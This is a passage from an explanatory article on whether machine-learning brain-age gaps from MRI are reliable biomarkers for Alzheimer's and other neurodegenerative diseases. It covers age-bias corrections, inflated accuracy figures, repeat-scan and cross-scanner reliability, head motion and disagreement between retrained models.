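# The reliability of machine-learning brain-age gaps as biomarkers in neurodegenerative disease

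## What the brain-age gap is and how it is calculated

Brain age is the age that a machine-learning model predicts for a person from a brain scan. The brain-age gap is the predicted age minus the person's real age, in years. A 60-year-old with a predicted age of 70 has a gap of +10, and one with a predicted age of 55 has a gap of −5. Researchers train the model on healthy people, so a positive gap means that the scan resembles those of older healthy people. Many researchers have proposed the gap as a biomarker (a measurable sign of a biological process) for Alzheimer's disease and other conditions in which brain tissue wastes away. Other names for the gap include BrainAGE, brain-PAD and brain-age delta.

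### What ageing and Alzheimer's disease do to a scan

Neurodegeneration is the progressive loss of the structure or function of nerve cells. T1-weighted MRI, the standard structural scan, shows grey matter, white matter and fluid in different shades, but it cannot show single cells. The cortex, a folded sheet of grey matter a few millimetres thick, covers the brain, and white matter lies beneath it. Where nerve cells and their connections disappear, the cortex thins, the grooves between its folds widen, and the fluid-filled ventricles in the middle of the brain expand. Doctors call this shrinkage atrophy.

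Ordinary ageing causes atrophy too. *Disentangling Neurodegeneration with Brain Age Gap Prediction Models* (Sihag, Mateos and Ribeiro, 2025) compared the thickness of 68 cortical regions in 206 cognitively normal people, 372 people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI, a decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia) and 118 people with Alzheimer's dementia. Average thickness fell with age in all three groups. The groups' average ages were all between 72 and 74, but the dementia group had the thinnest cortex and the cognitively normal group had the thickest. In MCI the thinning was mostly in the medial temporal lobes, on the inner side of the brain near its memory structures, and around the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes. In Alzheimer's dementia it covered most of the cortex and was worst in the medial temporal lobes and the entorhinal cortex within them.

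The brain-age gap depends on the overlap between the effects of aging and disease on the brain. A model that has learned to associate thin cortex with old age will assign a high age to a person with thin cortex, whatever caused the thinning. The model can therefore detect disease even if its training data included no patients, but the gap alone does not identify the cause.

Katja Franke, Christian Gaser and colleagues introduced the method in 2010 as BrainAGE, for "brain age gap estimation". In healthy adults aged 19 to 86, their model's predictions were off by an average of 4.9 years, according to the review *Ten Years of BrainAGE as a Neuroimaging Biomarker of Brain Aging* (Franke and Gaser, 2019). In 102 people with mild Alzheimer's disease, the average gap was +10 years, and much of the later interest in the method stems from that result.

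### From a scan to a gap

Researchers train brain-age models on scans of healthy people, each labelled with the person's age. Four collections supply a large share of the data in this field.

- ADNI, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, has followed healthy volunteers, people with MCI and people with Alzheimer's dementia at dozens of North American sites since 2004.
- OASIS-3, from Washington University in St Louis, is an open collection of repeated MRI and PET scans of middle-aged and older adults, some of whom developed dementia.
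- AIBL, the Australian Imaging, Biomarkers and Lifestyle study, is a similar long-term study of older Australians.
- UK Biobank has scanned tens of thousands of British volunteers, mostly without neurological disease, on near-identical machines.

The next step is to turn each scan into numbers. One T1-weighted scan contains about 1.2 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of brain tissue, far more than the number of people in most training sets. Many groups therefore use software such as FreeSurfer to measure the thickness, area or volume of named brain regions, and train their models on a few dozen or a few hundred of these measurements. BrainAGE instead blurred maps of brain tissue, reduced them to as few as 3,747 coarse voxels, and compressed those further with principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a smaller number of combinations. Deep neural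 networks can skip most of these steps and work from the image itself.

The next step is regression, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's weights until its predictions are as close as possible to the true ages of the people in the training set. The model may be an ordinary linear regression or a network with millions of weights, but both are trained to predict chronological age.

Researchers then test the model on healthy people whose scans played no part in the training. The usual score is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the miss in years, ignoring its sign:

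MAE = (1/n) × Σ |predicted age − true age|

The test scans must come from people who aren't in the training data. Otherwise, the measured error doesn't show how accurate the model would be for new people. *Mapping the brain-web morphology to characterise ageing and cognitive impairment* (Kitaura, Carnero Rosell and colleagues, 2026) reports an MAE of 4.07 years on OASIS-3 when each person's scans were kept in either the training or the test data, and 2.37 years when a person's scans could appear in both.

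An MAE is also hard to interpret without knowing the age range of the sample. *Mind the gap* (de Lange, Anatürk and colleagues, 2022) used two datasets, UK Biobank, with ages from 45 to 82 and a standard deviation of 7.5 years, and Cam-CAN, a Cambridge study with ages from 18 to 87 and a standard deviation of 18.4 years. Guessing the average age for everyone, without using the scans, gives an MAE of roughly 6 years in UK Biobank and 15 or 16 in Cam-CAN. An MAE of 5 years is therefore poor in UK Biobank and very good in Cam-CAN. A narrow age range makes the MAE look better but lowers the correlation between predicted and true age.

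To use the trained model, a researcher processes a new person's scan the same way as the training scans, runs the model on it, and subtracts the person's real age from the predicted age. Sihag and colleagues, for instance, trained a neural network on 611 healthy people from OASIS-3 and then computed gaps for the ADNI volunteers, whose scans were not in the training data.

Clinics don't need to train their own model, because several teams have published models that anyone can download. brainageR applies a statistical method, Gaussian process regression, to maps of grey matter, white matter and cerebrospinal fluid. The ENIGMA model, from an international consortium that pools imaging data, uses a table of regional measurements and has separate versions for men and women. DeepBrainNet, pyment and BrainAgeNeXt are deep networks that take a lightly processed image. Gaser, Kalc and Cole (2024),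 in *A perspective on brain-age estimation and its clinical promise*, point out that the field has no standard way of estimating brain age, and that changing any of the common steps can alter a model's accuracy and its sensitivity to disease.

No measurement exists that could settle which brain-age model is right, whereas a doctor can check a blood-pressure cuff against a sensor inside an artery. The models are trained to predict chronological age, which is already known, and the quantity of interest is the difference between the prediction and that age. Salih, Nichols and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Overview of Biological Age Estimation*, note that a perfect age predictor would give every person a gap of zero, which is one reason why better age prediction need not give a better biomarker.

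### Why the gap falls with age

Brain-age models overestimate the ages of younger people and underestimate the ages of older people, so the raw gap tends to be positive in the young and negative in the old even when everyone is healthy.

Regression pulls predictions towards the average of the training group, whatever the data are about. If scans contained no information on age, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error would be the group's average age for everyone, and anyone older than that would be predicted too young. Real scans contain a good deal of information on age, so predictions move from the average towards the true age, but not all the way.

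For least-squares regression the size of the effect follows in a few lines. Write y for true age and ŷ for predicted age. Least squares picks the weights that leave the errors, y − ŷ, uncorrelated with every feature. Since ŷ is a weighted sum of the features, the errors are uncorrelated with ŷ as well. Hence

Cov(ŷ, y) = Var(ŷ)

The share of the variation in age that the model accounts for, R², equals Var(ŷ)/Var(y). The slope of a line that relates predicted age to true age is Cov(ŷ, y)/Var(y), which is therefore also R². The gap is ŷ − y, and subtracting y takes 1 off the slope:

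slope of the gap on age = R² − 1

In a model with a respectable R² of 0.75, the gap has a slope of −0.25 against age. The slope is zero only when R² = 1. If the training group's mean age is 70, a healthy 80-year-old has an expected gap of 10 × (−0.25) = −2.5 years, and a healthy 60-year-old has an expected gap of +2.5 years.

The equality is exact for least squares on the training data. *Correlation Constraints for Regression Models* (Treder, Shock and colleagues, 2021) shows that the correlation between gap and age can never be positive in this case, and that regularisation makes it more negative. Regularisation is the common practice of shrinking a model's weights to stop it from fitting noise. *Estimation of brain age delta from brain imaging* (Smith, Vidaurre and colleagues, 2019) shows that noise in the brain measurements and recruiting only between fixed age limits also cause a negative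 correlation.

If the bias is not corrected, it distorts every comparison. With R² at 0.75, a patient group four years older than its control group would have an average gap one year too low, which would hide a real disease effect of one year. The bias can also create false effects. Butler, Chen and colleagues (2021) warned about this in *Pitfalls in brain age analyses*, and their preprint, *Statistical Pitfalls in Brain Age Analyses*, gives an example from young people aged 8 to 22. The raw gap correlated with performance on complex cognitive tasks at −0.30, but the correlation fell to −0.01 after the team removed the effect of age from the gap. The original correlation arose because older participants did better on the tests and had lower raw gaps.

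When a least-squares model predicts brain age, age accounts for 1 − R² of the variation in the raw gap, or a quarter at an R² of 0.75. *Issues and recommendations for the residual approach to quantifying cognitive resilience* (Elman, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in another branch of dementia research. It puts the threshold at a correlation of 0.71 between predictor and outcome, below which more than half of the variation in the residual comes from the variable the researcher meant to set aside.

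### Two corrections

Both common remedies, which researchers call age-bias corrections, begin by fitting a straight line to healthy people, with true age on one axis and predicted age on the other:

predicted age ≈ a + b × true age

In the example above, b is 0.75 and a is 17.5, so the line gives an 80-year-old a predicted age of 77.5.

One remedy subtracts from the raw gap the gap that the line predicts for a healthy person of the same age. The other rescales the prediction by subtracting *a* from the model's output and dividing the result by *b*, then subtracts the person's true age.

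| Method | Brain age | Brain-age gap |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80.5 | +0.5 |
| Subtract the fitted line | 83.0 | +3.0 |
| Divide by the fitted slope | 84.0 | +4.0 |

One scan and one model have given three gaps, one uncorrected and two corrected. The gap corrected by division equals the gap corrected by subtraction divided by the slope, b. Treder and colleagues prove that the two sets of corrected gaps correlate perfectly, so any ranking of people or correlation with a memory test is the same under either. The gaps still differ in years. With a slope of 0.75, their spread is a third wider after division than after subtraction, and with a weaker model whose slope was 0.5 it would be twice as wide. For a group whose ages have a standard deviation of 8 years and a model with an R² of 0.75, the standard deviation of the gaps is 4.0 years before correction, 3.5 after subtraction and 4.6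 after division.

Treder and colleagues prefer division because they think a correction should change the model's predictions and not the data. Researchers have not settled on one method. *Regional brain aging signatures predict mortality through neurovascular immune mechanisms* (2026) divides by the slope, while *Deviation in development of dorsal association tracts during preadolescence* (2026) subtracts the fitted line. Comparing "a gap of five years" across papers therefore requires knowing which correction each team used.

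The correction also depends on whose data the line is fitted to. Some teams fit it to the people under study, but then one person's corrected gap depends on who else was in the sample, and the method doesn't help with a single patient in a clinic. Fitting the line to healthy people from the training data avoids this, though the line may then suit the new group less well. A third option is to leave the gap uncorrected and include age as a covariate, an extra variable that the analysis holds constant. Gaser and colleagues think this may be the most transparent choice for group research, since it should lead to the same conclusions as correcting the gap, but it gives no corrected number for an individual.

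### Accuracy before correction

If a broken model outputs 70 for every scan, the raw gap is always 70 minus the person's age, which is +8 for a 62-year-old and −5 for a 75-year-old. The line fitted to these gaps is also 70 minus age, so subtracting it makes every corrected gap zero. Adding the corrected gap back to the person's age then gives a "corrected brain age" equal to their true age, with an MAE of zero and a correlation with age of 1. These perfect scores come entirely from the correction, because its formula contains the true age.

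Real models are less extreme, but the inflation is there in all of them, and Butler and colleagues worked out its size. If r is the honest correlation between predicted and true age in a linear model, and the researcher fits the correction on the same people, the correlation after subtraction is

1 / √(1 + r²(1 − r²))

Correcting predicted ages for age bias inflates their correlation with actual age. A correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.92 after correction, and the corrected value never falls below 0.89, whatever the model. One preprint lists published cases, including an analysis by Smith and colleagues in which the correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.99. The mean absolute error (MAE) is misleading in the same way. Smith and colleagues observed that the smallest corrected gaps in one of their comparisons came from a model that had failed completely.

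De Lange and colleagues shuffled the ages of 10, 25, 50 and then 75 per cent of the people in their data, so that the models had less and less to learn from. Corrected scores still indicated high accuracy, even for models that had performed poorly before correction.

Dividing by the slope does not make a model look more accurate in this way. It cannot be applied to the broken model, whose slope is zero, and it slightly increases the MAE of a working model. Treder and colleagues found that, on the same test scans, subtraction reduced an ordinary linear model's MAE from 5.31 to 4.95 years and division increased it to 5.82.

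Uncorrected accuracy is therefore the more useful figure. Kitaura and colleagues report both figures for OASIS-3, 4.07 years before subtraction and 3.29 after, and treat the first as the measure of what the model can do from the scan alone. The preadolescence study mentioned above corrects its gaps but reports only uncorrected accuracy. When an older paper reports a very low MAE, the methods section is worth checking for this correction. *Benchmarking the generalizability of brain age models* (2022) reports a median MAE of 0.88 years after correction and cautions that the improvement may be artificial.

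### Effect size, validity and reliability

A one-year gap from one model is not equivalent to a one-year gap from another, so studies that compare patients with healthy people often report Cohen's d. This is the difference between the two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, which measures the spread within the groups. In the ADNI comparison by Sihag and colleagues, the average gap was 4.66 years in Alzheimer's dementia, with a standard deviation of 4.04, and 0 in healthy people, with a standard deviation of 2.9. The pooled standard deviation is about 3.4 years, so d is about 1.4. For MCI, the average gap was 1.23 years and d is about 0.4, so the MCI and healthy groups largely overlap. Switching between the two corrections leaves d unchanged, because division scales the difference and the spread by the same factor.

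A large d is evidence of validity, meaning that a number measures what its users say it measures. Users of the brain-age gap usually say it measures how far ageing or disease has advanced in a particular brain. Because there is no true brain age to compare against, researchers can support this claim only indirectly, from differences between groups, links to disease proteins and what happens to people later.

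*Brain-age in midlife is associated with accelerated biological aging and cognitive decline* reports brain ages from 24 to 72 among 869 members of the Dunedin Study, a New Zealand cohort born in 1972–73, all scanned at 45. Age bias cannot explain differences among people of the same age, so the differences must come from the brains or the scans. It is harder to say whether they reflect ageing. Gaser and colleagues give the example of a person who has had large ventricles since childhood, whose scan may suggest an older brain even though their brain has not aged faster.

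Reliability is whether a measure gives the same number again under repeat conditions. Researchers usually express it as an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from real differences between people, on a scale from 0 to 1. A measure can be reliable without being valid, and Franke and Gaser's review gives an example. Twenty healthy volunteers with an average age of 23 had two scans in the same scanner, a short time apart. The ICC was high, at 0.93, but the average gap was +13.8 years on the first scan and +12.8 on the second.

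## Scanning the same person twice

The simplest test of a brain-age model is to scan someone twice, before their brain has had time to change, and compare the two predictions. Any difference must come from the scanner, the software, or how the person lay and moved. Tang, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal brain-age predictions comprising long-duration spaceflight missions*, ran this test on cosmonauts, astronauts and matched controls aged 35 to 58. They took two T1-weighted scans about half an hour apart at each visit and ran all 163 pairs through three published models.

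From such pairs researchers usually report the ICC and two further statistics. The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the typical random error of a single scan, in years. To calculate it, researchers take the difference between each person's two predictions, find the standard deviation of those differences, and divide by √2, because each difference contains the errors of two scans:

SEM = standard deviation of the differences / √2

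The minimal detectable change (MDC) is a threshold for comparing two scans of one person:

MDC = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

The √2 appears again because a change is also a difference between two scans, and the 1.96 is there because 95 per cent of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. If a brain has not changed, its two predictions should differ by more than the MDC only about one time in 20.

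For MCCQRNN, a neural network that uses grey-matter maps, the differences between repeat scans had a standard deviation of 1.90 years. This gives a standard error of measurement (SEM) of about 1.35 years and a minimal detectable change (MDC) of about 3.7 years. The other two models were S4_R4 + GPR, which applies Gaussian process regression to grey-matter maps, and CNN3, a deep network that uses the whole image.

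| Model | ICC | SEM (years) | MDC (years) | MAE (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCCQRNN | 0.94 | 1.35 | 3.73 | 4.02 |
| S4_R4 + GPR | 0.94 | 1.38 | 3.81 | 6.03 |
| CNN3 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 2.24 | 11.1 |

With MCCQRNN, 12 of the pairs differed by more than 3.73 years, although nobody's brain had aged in half an hour.

These thresholds are large compared with many of the gaps reported in patients. Moqadam, Dadar and Zeighami (2024), in *Investigating the impact of motion in the scanner on brain age predictions*, list published averages of about 5 to 11 years in Alzheimer's disease. In MCI, the averages range from −0.5 years in people whose condition stayed stable to 8.7 years in one group that progressed. For a single scan, the 95 per cent margin is 1.96 × SEM, or about ±2.7 years for the two grey-matter models. The average MCI gap of 1.23 years that Sihag and colleagues found is well within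 that margin, though a gap of 8 years would far exceed it.

Random error matters much less in group studies because it averages out over many people. With an SEM of 1.35 years and 100 patients, it adds only about 0.14 years of uncertainty to the group's average gap. Tang and colleagues found that the cosmonauts' average gap was 0.84 years higher just after a mission than before it. Researchers could establish a shift of that size in a large enough group, but could not detect it in any one cosmonaut. With 22 cosmonauts, the group result did not survive correction for multiple comparisons.

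CNN3 had the best repeatability in the table and by far the worst accuracy. It overestimated ages by 11 years on average, and its developers told Tang and colleagues that they had trained it mostly on people over 60. The team dropped it from the rest of the analysis. As with the young volunteers in Franke and Gaser's review, an error that is the same in both scans does not lower the ICC.

### Predicted age or gap?

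The ICC can be written in terms of the SEM:

ICC = 1 − SEM² / total variance

The total variance is the variance of the measured quantity across everyone in the sample, so the same measurement error gives different ICCs in different samples. With an SEM of 1.35 years, the ICC is 0.99 if predicted ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, as they might in a sample aged 20 to 80. At a standard deviation of 5.5 years the ICC is 0.94, the value Tang and colleagues reported for MCCQRNN. If the measured quantity is the gap instead, and gaps have a standard deviation of 3 years, the ICC is 0.80. Over a short interval, the SEM and the MDC are the same for predicted age and for the gap, because subtracting the same age from both predictions leaves their difference unchanged.

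It therefore matters whether a study measured the reliability of predicted age or of the gap. Tang and colleagues appear, from the wording of their paper, to have used predicted age. Hanson, Adkins and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the reliability of brain age algorithms*, calculated both for 138 healthy adults who lay still for one scan and nodded their heads during others. Between the still scan and the one with the most nodding, the ICC for DeepBrainNet was about 0.95 for predicted age and 0.79 for the gap. For brainageR, it was 0.71 and 0.35. The lower figures are the relevant ones because the gap is the proposed biomarker.

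Even an ICC on the gap can make a poor model look good if the gap hasn't been corrected for age bias. The broken model that outputs 70 for every scan gives each person the same raw gap every time, but gives people of different ages different gaps, so its ICC is a perfect 1. *Beyond Feature Reliability* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study using functional MRI, which records brain activity, includes a similar baseline that guesses the average age for all 480 participants. It had a repeat difference of 0.00 years and an MAE of 9.19.

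In an early and influential study, *Predicting brain age with deep learning from raw imaging data*, Cole, Poudel and colleagues (2016) scanned 20 healthy people twice on one scanner, about four weeks apart, and calculated the ICC of the uncorrected gap. Across two methods and four kinds of input, the ICCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.99. The 0.99 came from Gaussian process regression on nearly unprocessed images, the least accurate combination in the study (MAE 11.8 years, correlation with age 0.57). When a model is that inaccurate, much of the uncorrected gap is the person's age with its sign reversed, which barely changes in four weeks.

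Correcting for age bias can make repeat measurements appear to agree better than they do. *Brain-age estimation with a low-cost EEG-headset*, a study of brain age from electrical activity at the scalp, tested 84 people twice, a week apart. After correction, the correlation between sessions rose from 0.77 to 0.94, but the average disagreement grew from 3.8 to 4.6 years. As with corrected accuracy, the correlation probably rose because some corrections add true age to the result, so the disagreement in years is the more trustworthy measure.

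Chang and colleagues also tried to reduce the noise during training, using repeat scans to penalise combinations of brain measurements that varied between scans of the same person. The average difference between same-visit scans fell from 2.86 to 2.33 years. The MAE also fell, from 5.43 to 5.10 years, so the improved consistency did not come from predicting the average age for everyone.

Public brain-age packages give fairly repeatable results on the standard structural scan. Dörfel, Arenas-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of brain age using structural magnetic resonance imaging*, compared six packages and found ICCs of 0.94 to 0.98 for the best three: brainageR, pyment and MCCQRNN. Figures like these influence which model a trial uses. *Brain age gap reduction following exercise mirrors clinical improvements in schizophrenia* justifies using brainageR by its ICC of 0.98 and average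 difference of 1.27 years between scans within a year. If the differences follow a normal distribution, that average implies an MDC of about 3.1 years. This is precise enough to compare groups of patients, but a single patient's improvement would have to be large to be detected.

### Changing the protocol or the scanner

All these thresholds assume that scans of the same person differ only by chance, but hospitals also change how they scan, commonly by adopting a faster sequence. In *Ultra-fast MRI for brain-age prediction in a real-world cognitive disorders clinic*, Navarro-González, de Luis-García and colleagues (2026) scanned 147 patients at a London memory clinic with a standard sequence of just over five minutes and a faster one of about a minute and a half, on the same machine. They ran both scans through six public packages. The ICC for predicted age between the two sequences was at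 least 0.93 for every package.

The faster scan nevertheless lowered the average gap from brainageR by 3.1 years and raised the one from ENIGMA by 1.6 years. An ICC can stay high despite a shift of this size when predicted ages vary widely. For brainageR, the correlation between the two sequences was 0.96 and the ICC, which constant offsets also lower, was 0.93. A three-year shift would produce roughly that difference when predicted ages have a standard deviation of 12 years.

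Navarro-González and colleagues suggest correcting each package for its own offset when a study mixes the two sequences, but their data give reason to doubt that one constant per package would be enough. The gap was 5 to 8 years larger in patients with neurodegenerative disorders than in people who had memory complaints but no such diagnosis, and for brainageR and DeepBrainNet the faster scan widened this difference by about another 2.6 years. The offset therefore differed between the two groups, and a correction calculated from one would be wrong for the other.

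A subgroup of 15 people was scanned again about a month later, and their predicted ages had ICCs of 0.92 to 0.98 when both scans used the same sequence. With so few people, the estimates are imprecise, and the 95 per cent interval around the lowest runs from 0.73 to 0.97.

Brain-age estimates are less reliable when the second scan is done on a different machine. Cole and colleagues had 11 people scanned in both London and Amsterdam, on machines from different manufacturers, and the ICCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.96. Models that used processed grey-matter maps stayed most reliable. The ICC for the deep network that used nearly raw images fell from 0.94 on one scanner to 0.66 across the two.

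*Repeatability and reproducibility of brain age estimates in multiple sclerosis* (Bos, van Nederpelt and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest figures. Thirty people with multiple sclerosis, an inflammatory disease that also destroys nerve tissue, and 10 healthy people each had six scans within four hours, two on each of three scanners. Between the two scans on each scanner, they got up, walked a few steps and lay down again. The ICCs for the gap were above 0.93 within each scanner for all three models. The team also calculated the smallest detectable change, another name for the MDC.

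| Model | Same scanner (years) | Different scanners (years) |
|---|---|---|
| brainageR | 2.07 | 6.56 |
| DeepBrainNet | 2.41 | 22.7 |
| MIDI | 3.21 | 5.57 |

DeepBrainNet consistently gave lower ages on the General Electric scanner than on the two Siemens machines, possibly because its training data lacked scans of that type, as Bos and colleagues suggest. The ICC between scanners for brainageR was above 0.93, which most guidelines call excellent, yet one person's gap could differ by more than six years between machines without any change in the brain. With that model, the average difference between the patients and the healthy people was only about four years. The gap of anyone who moves between hospitals, or whose hospital replaces its scanner, could therefore change by more than the average effect of the disease.

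### Head motion

People with dementia find it harder to lie still during a scan. Motion blurs the boundary between grey and white matter, so software measures a thinner cortex and brain-age models predict a higher age. Moqadam et al. and Hanson et al. both studied this effect using a public Hungarian dataset of 148 healthy adults, each scanned three times: lying still, nodding five times and nodding ten times.

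Moqadam and colleagues trained their own models on healthy adults from Cam-CAN and tested them on 121 of the volunteers. With a model based on grey-matter maps, the average gap rose by 0.95 years in the scan with five nods and by 2.35 years in the scan with ten. With cortical thickness, the increases were 2.28 and 3.46 years. The last figure is close to the MDCs in the spaceflight study, but motion tends to raise the gap, so averaging over many patients would not remove this error. If patients move more than controls, part of the difference between their gaps will be due to motion.

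The public packages differed widely in Hanson and colleagues' comparison. brainageR estimated people to be 5.4 years older on average in the ten-nod scan than in the still one, and its MAE rose from 4.0 to 7.2 years. DeepBrainNet's estimates changed by less than a year on average, as did pyment's, though pyment's shifted towards younger ages. This nearly reverses the ranking from the multiple sclerosis study, where brainageR was far less affected than DeepBrainNet by a change of scanner. Evidence that a package is reliable therefore applies only to the kinds of disturbance that have been tested.

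Deliberate nodding by healthy, mostly young volunteers only approximates the restlessness of an older patient. Still, the models may already rely on motion. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* points out that older people move more in the scanner than young adults do, so an algorithm can learn to use traces of motion as a sign of age.

Moqadam and colleagues recommend rating each scan for motion and holding the rating constant in the analysis. Where nobody can rate the scans by eye, they suggest using the Euler number, which counts defects in the software's reconstruction of the cortical surface and accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in their visual ratings. Both methods are for group studies, and shorter scans may help individuals more. Navarro-González and colleagues excluded six patients because only the standard scan failed their quality checks, and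 two because only the fast scan did.

### Hundreds of scans of one person

Scanning many people twice shows the typical error, while scanning one person many times shows how that error varies. Korbmacher, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations on brain age predictions from repeatedly sampled data across time*, applied pyment to four healthy men. Three had between 25 and 40 scans each on one scanner in Bergen over about a year. The fourth had more than 500 scans at 116 sites over three years.

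Brain age barely followed real age in any of them. Only the traveller's scans showed a significant correlation, 0.38 on 3-tesla scanners and 0.06 on weaker 1.5-tesla machines. However, a year is too short for a fair test. The Bergen men's gaps had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.5 years across scans, while their ages had one of less than 0.4 years. With that much noise, even a model that tracked ageing perfectly on average would reach a correlation of only about 0.3.

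*Patch‐wise brain age longitudinal reliability* reports much closer tracking, with an MAE of 0.63 years for one volunteer over 99 time points. Its figures imply that the volunteer's age had a standard deviation of about 3.3 years across the scans, so there was far more ageing to detect. The comparison is fair only if the training data contained no scans of the same person.

For the traveller, the standard deviation of the gap was 2.5 years at 1.5 tesla and 3.5 years at 3 tesla, giving MDCs of roughly 7 and 10 years. For the Bergen men, who were always scanned on the same machine, the MDC is 3 to 4 years, in line with the spaceflight study. The traveller's average gap also changed with the magnet, from −1.25 years at 1.5 tesla to −4.15 years at 3 tesla. Two automated measures of image quality predicted brain age in the Bergen men, but none did in the traveller after the team allowed for scanner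 differences and multiple tests.

One of the Bergen men was 40, and his average predicted age over 25 scans was 31. The gap of −9.8 years was one of the most consistent results in the study, with a standard deviation of only 1.5. He may have an unusually youthful brain, or the model may underestimate his age. Korbmacher and colleagues note that its training data contained few people of about his age, and healthy people within five years of him had an average gap of −2.9 years with a standard deviation of 4.7, so his gap is low but within the ordinary range. Another 25 scans on the same machine would give nearly the same average and would not show which explanation is right.

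## Training the same model again, or choosing a different one

Repeat scans test a single trained model, but training the same design again on the same data would produce a slightly different model, called a model replicate. The replicate will give most people a somewhat different brain age. Choosing another network design, or other measurements from the same scans, can change the result more. The person's brain is the same throughout, so when two models give different gaps, at least one of them is wrong.

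### Why two training runs differ

Ordinary linear regression gives the same result every time it is fitted to the same data, because one set of weights has the smallest error and can be calculated directly. A deep network has millions of weights, and very different sets of weights can predict age about equally well. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, each based on a few scans. The result depends on the starting weights, the order of the scans, and augmentation, the random shifts, flips and distortions that researchers apply to training images to add variety. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step. To make a replicate, researchers retrain the network with a different random seed, the number from which the computer generates all these random choices.

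Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic can also make two training runs differ. Gonzalez-Pepe, Sivakolunthu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain but Useful*, studied this in FastSurfer, a faster alternative to FreeSurfer that uses neural networks to outline brain regions. They retrained it with tiny random errors added to the arithmetic, and separately with 15 different seeds, then compared the outlines the copies drew on the same scans. The regions that varied most with arithmetic errors also tended to vary most with different seeds (rank correlation 0.88). Every cortical region varied more between retrained copies of FastSurfer than between runs of FreeSurfer with similar arithmetic noise. Of 33 subcortical regions, 12 varied more and 3 varied less.

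When a neural network measures the brain regions, randomness in its training can therefore affect even a brain-age model that is a plain regression. Everyone who downloads the same release of FastSurfer gets the same copy, so this variation would only appear when the developers retrain it. Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues did not measure how much one person's gap varies between copies, but they found that age models trained on measurements from all 15 copies had a lower MAE than models trained on measurements from one.

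### Equal error, different gaps

Two replicates usually have almost the same MAE, but they can disagree about individuals. Suppose one network gives four people gaps of +3, −3, +3 and −3 years, and its replicate gives them +3, +3, −3 and −3. Both have an MAE of 3 years, but the correlation between the two sets of gaps is zero. Jonsson, Bjornsdottir and colleagues raised this possibility about their own method in *Brain age prediction using deep learning uncovers associated sequence variants* (2019).

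Papers often report the correlation between the ages that two replicates predict. As with repeat scans, agreement on predicted age looks better than agreement on the gap. If r is that correlation, and true age accounts for the same share R² of the variation in each set, the correlation that remains after removing age from both is

correlation between corrected gaps = (r − R²) / (1 − R²)

If two models each had an R² of 0.81 and unrelated errors, their predicted ages would still correlate at 0.81. The formula correctly gives a correlation of zero between their corrected gaps. Even if the predicted ages correlated at 0.96, the corrected gaps would correlate at only 0.79.

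### Running a replicate check

Researchers can measure the disagreement directly with a replicate check, in which they train several copies of the model with different seeds, run them all on the same test scans, and calculate the standard deviation of each person's gap across the copies. Jonsson and colleagues did this before they searched for genetic variants linked to the gap. They trained their method on healthy Icelanders, adjusted it on a second dataset and applied it to 12,395 people in UK Biobank, then repeated the procedure four times. The ICC of the gap across the five runs was 0.86. Gaps in that sample had a standard deviation of about 4 years, so the typical spread between runs was 4 × √(1 − 0.86), or about 1.5 years per person.

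That figure could be too low or too high. The four new runs had MAEs of 4.6 to 5.5 years, against 3.6 for the original, because the team did not restart training when a network got stuck at a poor solution, although it had done so for the original. Better replicates might have agreed more closely. But all five runs probably shared the usual age bias, which raises the ICC of an uncorrected gap.

The next step is to calculate the difference between the average gaps of patients and controls separately for each copy, and then the standard deviation of those differences. If the seed only added random noise to each person, this spread would be small. With a noise of 2 years per person, 95 patients and 440 controls, it would be

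2 × √(1/95 + 1/440) ≈ 0.23 years

A constant offset between copies does not matter here, because it shifts patients and controls equally. A spread well above 0.23 years would mean that the disease changes the copies' predictions by different amounts, for instance because one copy relies more on the regions that the disease damages. Five copies give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the differences are normally distributed, the 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one.

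The usual remedy is an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several copies. Averaging K copies divides the random part of the error by √K, so five copies reduce a 2-year spread to 2/√5, or about 0.9 years. Averaging is also safer than keeping only the most accurate copy, which can weaken the disease signal. It does nothing about errors that the copies have in common:

error of the average = √(shared error² + seed error² / K)

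If retrained copies of a model share an error of 3 years and each has a further error of 2 years from its random seed, a single copy is off by about 3.6 years and the average of five by about 3.1. Averaging even a thousand copies would still leave an error of about 3 years. Shared errors include age bias and, probably, the effects of head motion and unfamiliar scanners. Comparing the copies cannot reveal these errors, because every copy has them.

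Networks trained on different versions of the scan share fewer errors than networks trained on the same version. Peng, Gong and colleagues (2020) introduced SFCN, a small convolutional network, in *Accurate brain age prediction with lightweight deep neural networks*. They trained 20 copies, five on each of four versions: grey-matter maps, white-matter maps, and T1-weighted images aligned to a standard brain in two ways. The average of the 20 won a 2019 competition among 79 teams with an MAE of 2.90 years. In a follow-up, *Optimising a Simple Fully Convolutional Network for Accurate Brain Age Prediction*, three of the four versions had nearly identical MAEs, from 3.89 to 3.93 years, but gaps still correlated more closely between networks trained on the same version. Mixing versions therefore improves age prediction more than adding seeds would, but the resulting gap blends several slightly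 different quantities.

### Five architectures on the same patients

A network's architecture is its design, including how many layers it has, how they connect and what they output. *Analysis of Brain Age Gap across Subject Cohorts and Prediction Model Architectures* (Dular and Špiclin, 2024) is the most direct test of whether architecture matters for dementia. Dular and Špiclin trained five architectures on the same 2,012 healthy people from seven public datasets. They trained each one five times from different random starting points and averaged the five predictions. 2D VGG uses 15 slices of the brain, and the other four use the whole volume. RelationNet learns from pairs of people, while SFCN outputs a probability for each two-year age band.

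They then applied the ensembles to people from datasets not used in training. AIBL supplied 95 people with Alzheimer's dementia, 95 with MCI and 440 healthy controls. UK Biobank supplied 201 people with sleep apnoea, 454 with diabetes, 114 with multiple sclerosis, 58 with Parkinson's disease and 1,347 controls. For each architecture, they subtracted the average error in the controls, so that the controls had an average gap of zero.

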